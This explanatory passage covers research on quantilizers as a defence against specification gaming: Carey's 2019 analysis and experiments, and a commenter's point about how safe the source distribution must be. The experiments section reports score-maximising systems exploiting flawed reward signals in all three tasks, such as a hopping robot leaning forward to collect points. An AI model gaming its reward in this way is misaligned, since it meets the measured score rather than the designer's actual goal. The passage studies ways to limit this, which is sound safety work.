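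Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee for average performance fails if the score can underrate outputs without limit. The source might then perform well on average only because a few outputs are much better than their scores suggest, and a quantilizer could drop those while keeping the harmful ones. The limit on how often bad outputs occur would still hold.

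Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the aim was to stay upright and move forward. Systems that maximised the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers had to learn from a limited set of recordings, and in pinball the top eighth of 380 games gave them fewer than 50 to learn from.

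A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that the trade-off between power and safety matters less than whether the source is safe to begin with. To guarantee a rate of bad answers of at most one in a million while choosing from the top tenth of the source's answers, a developer would need a source with a rate of at most one in ten million. Confirming that rate by plain sampling would take about 30 million answers with no bad ones among them.
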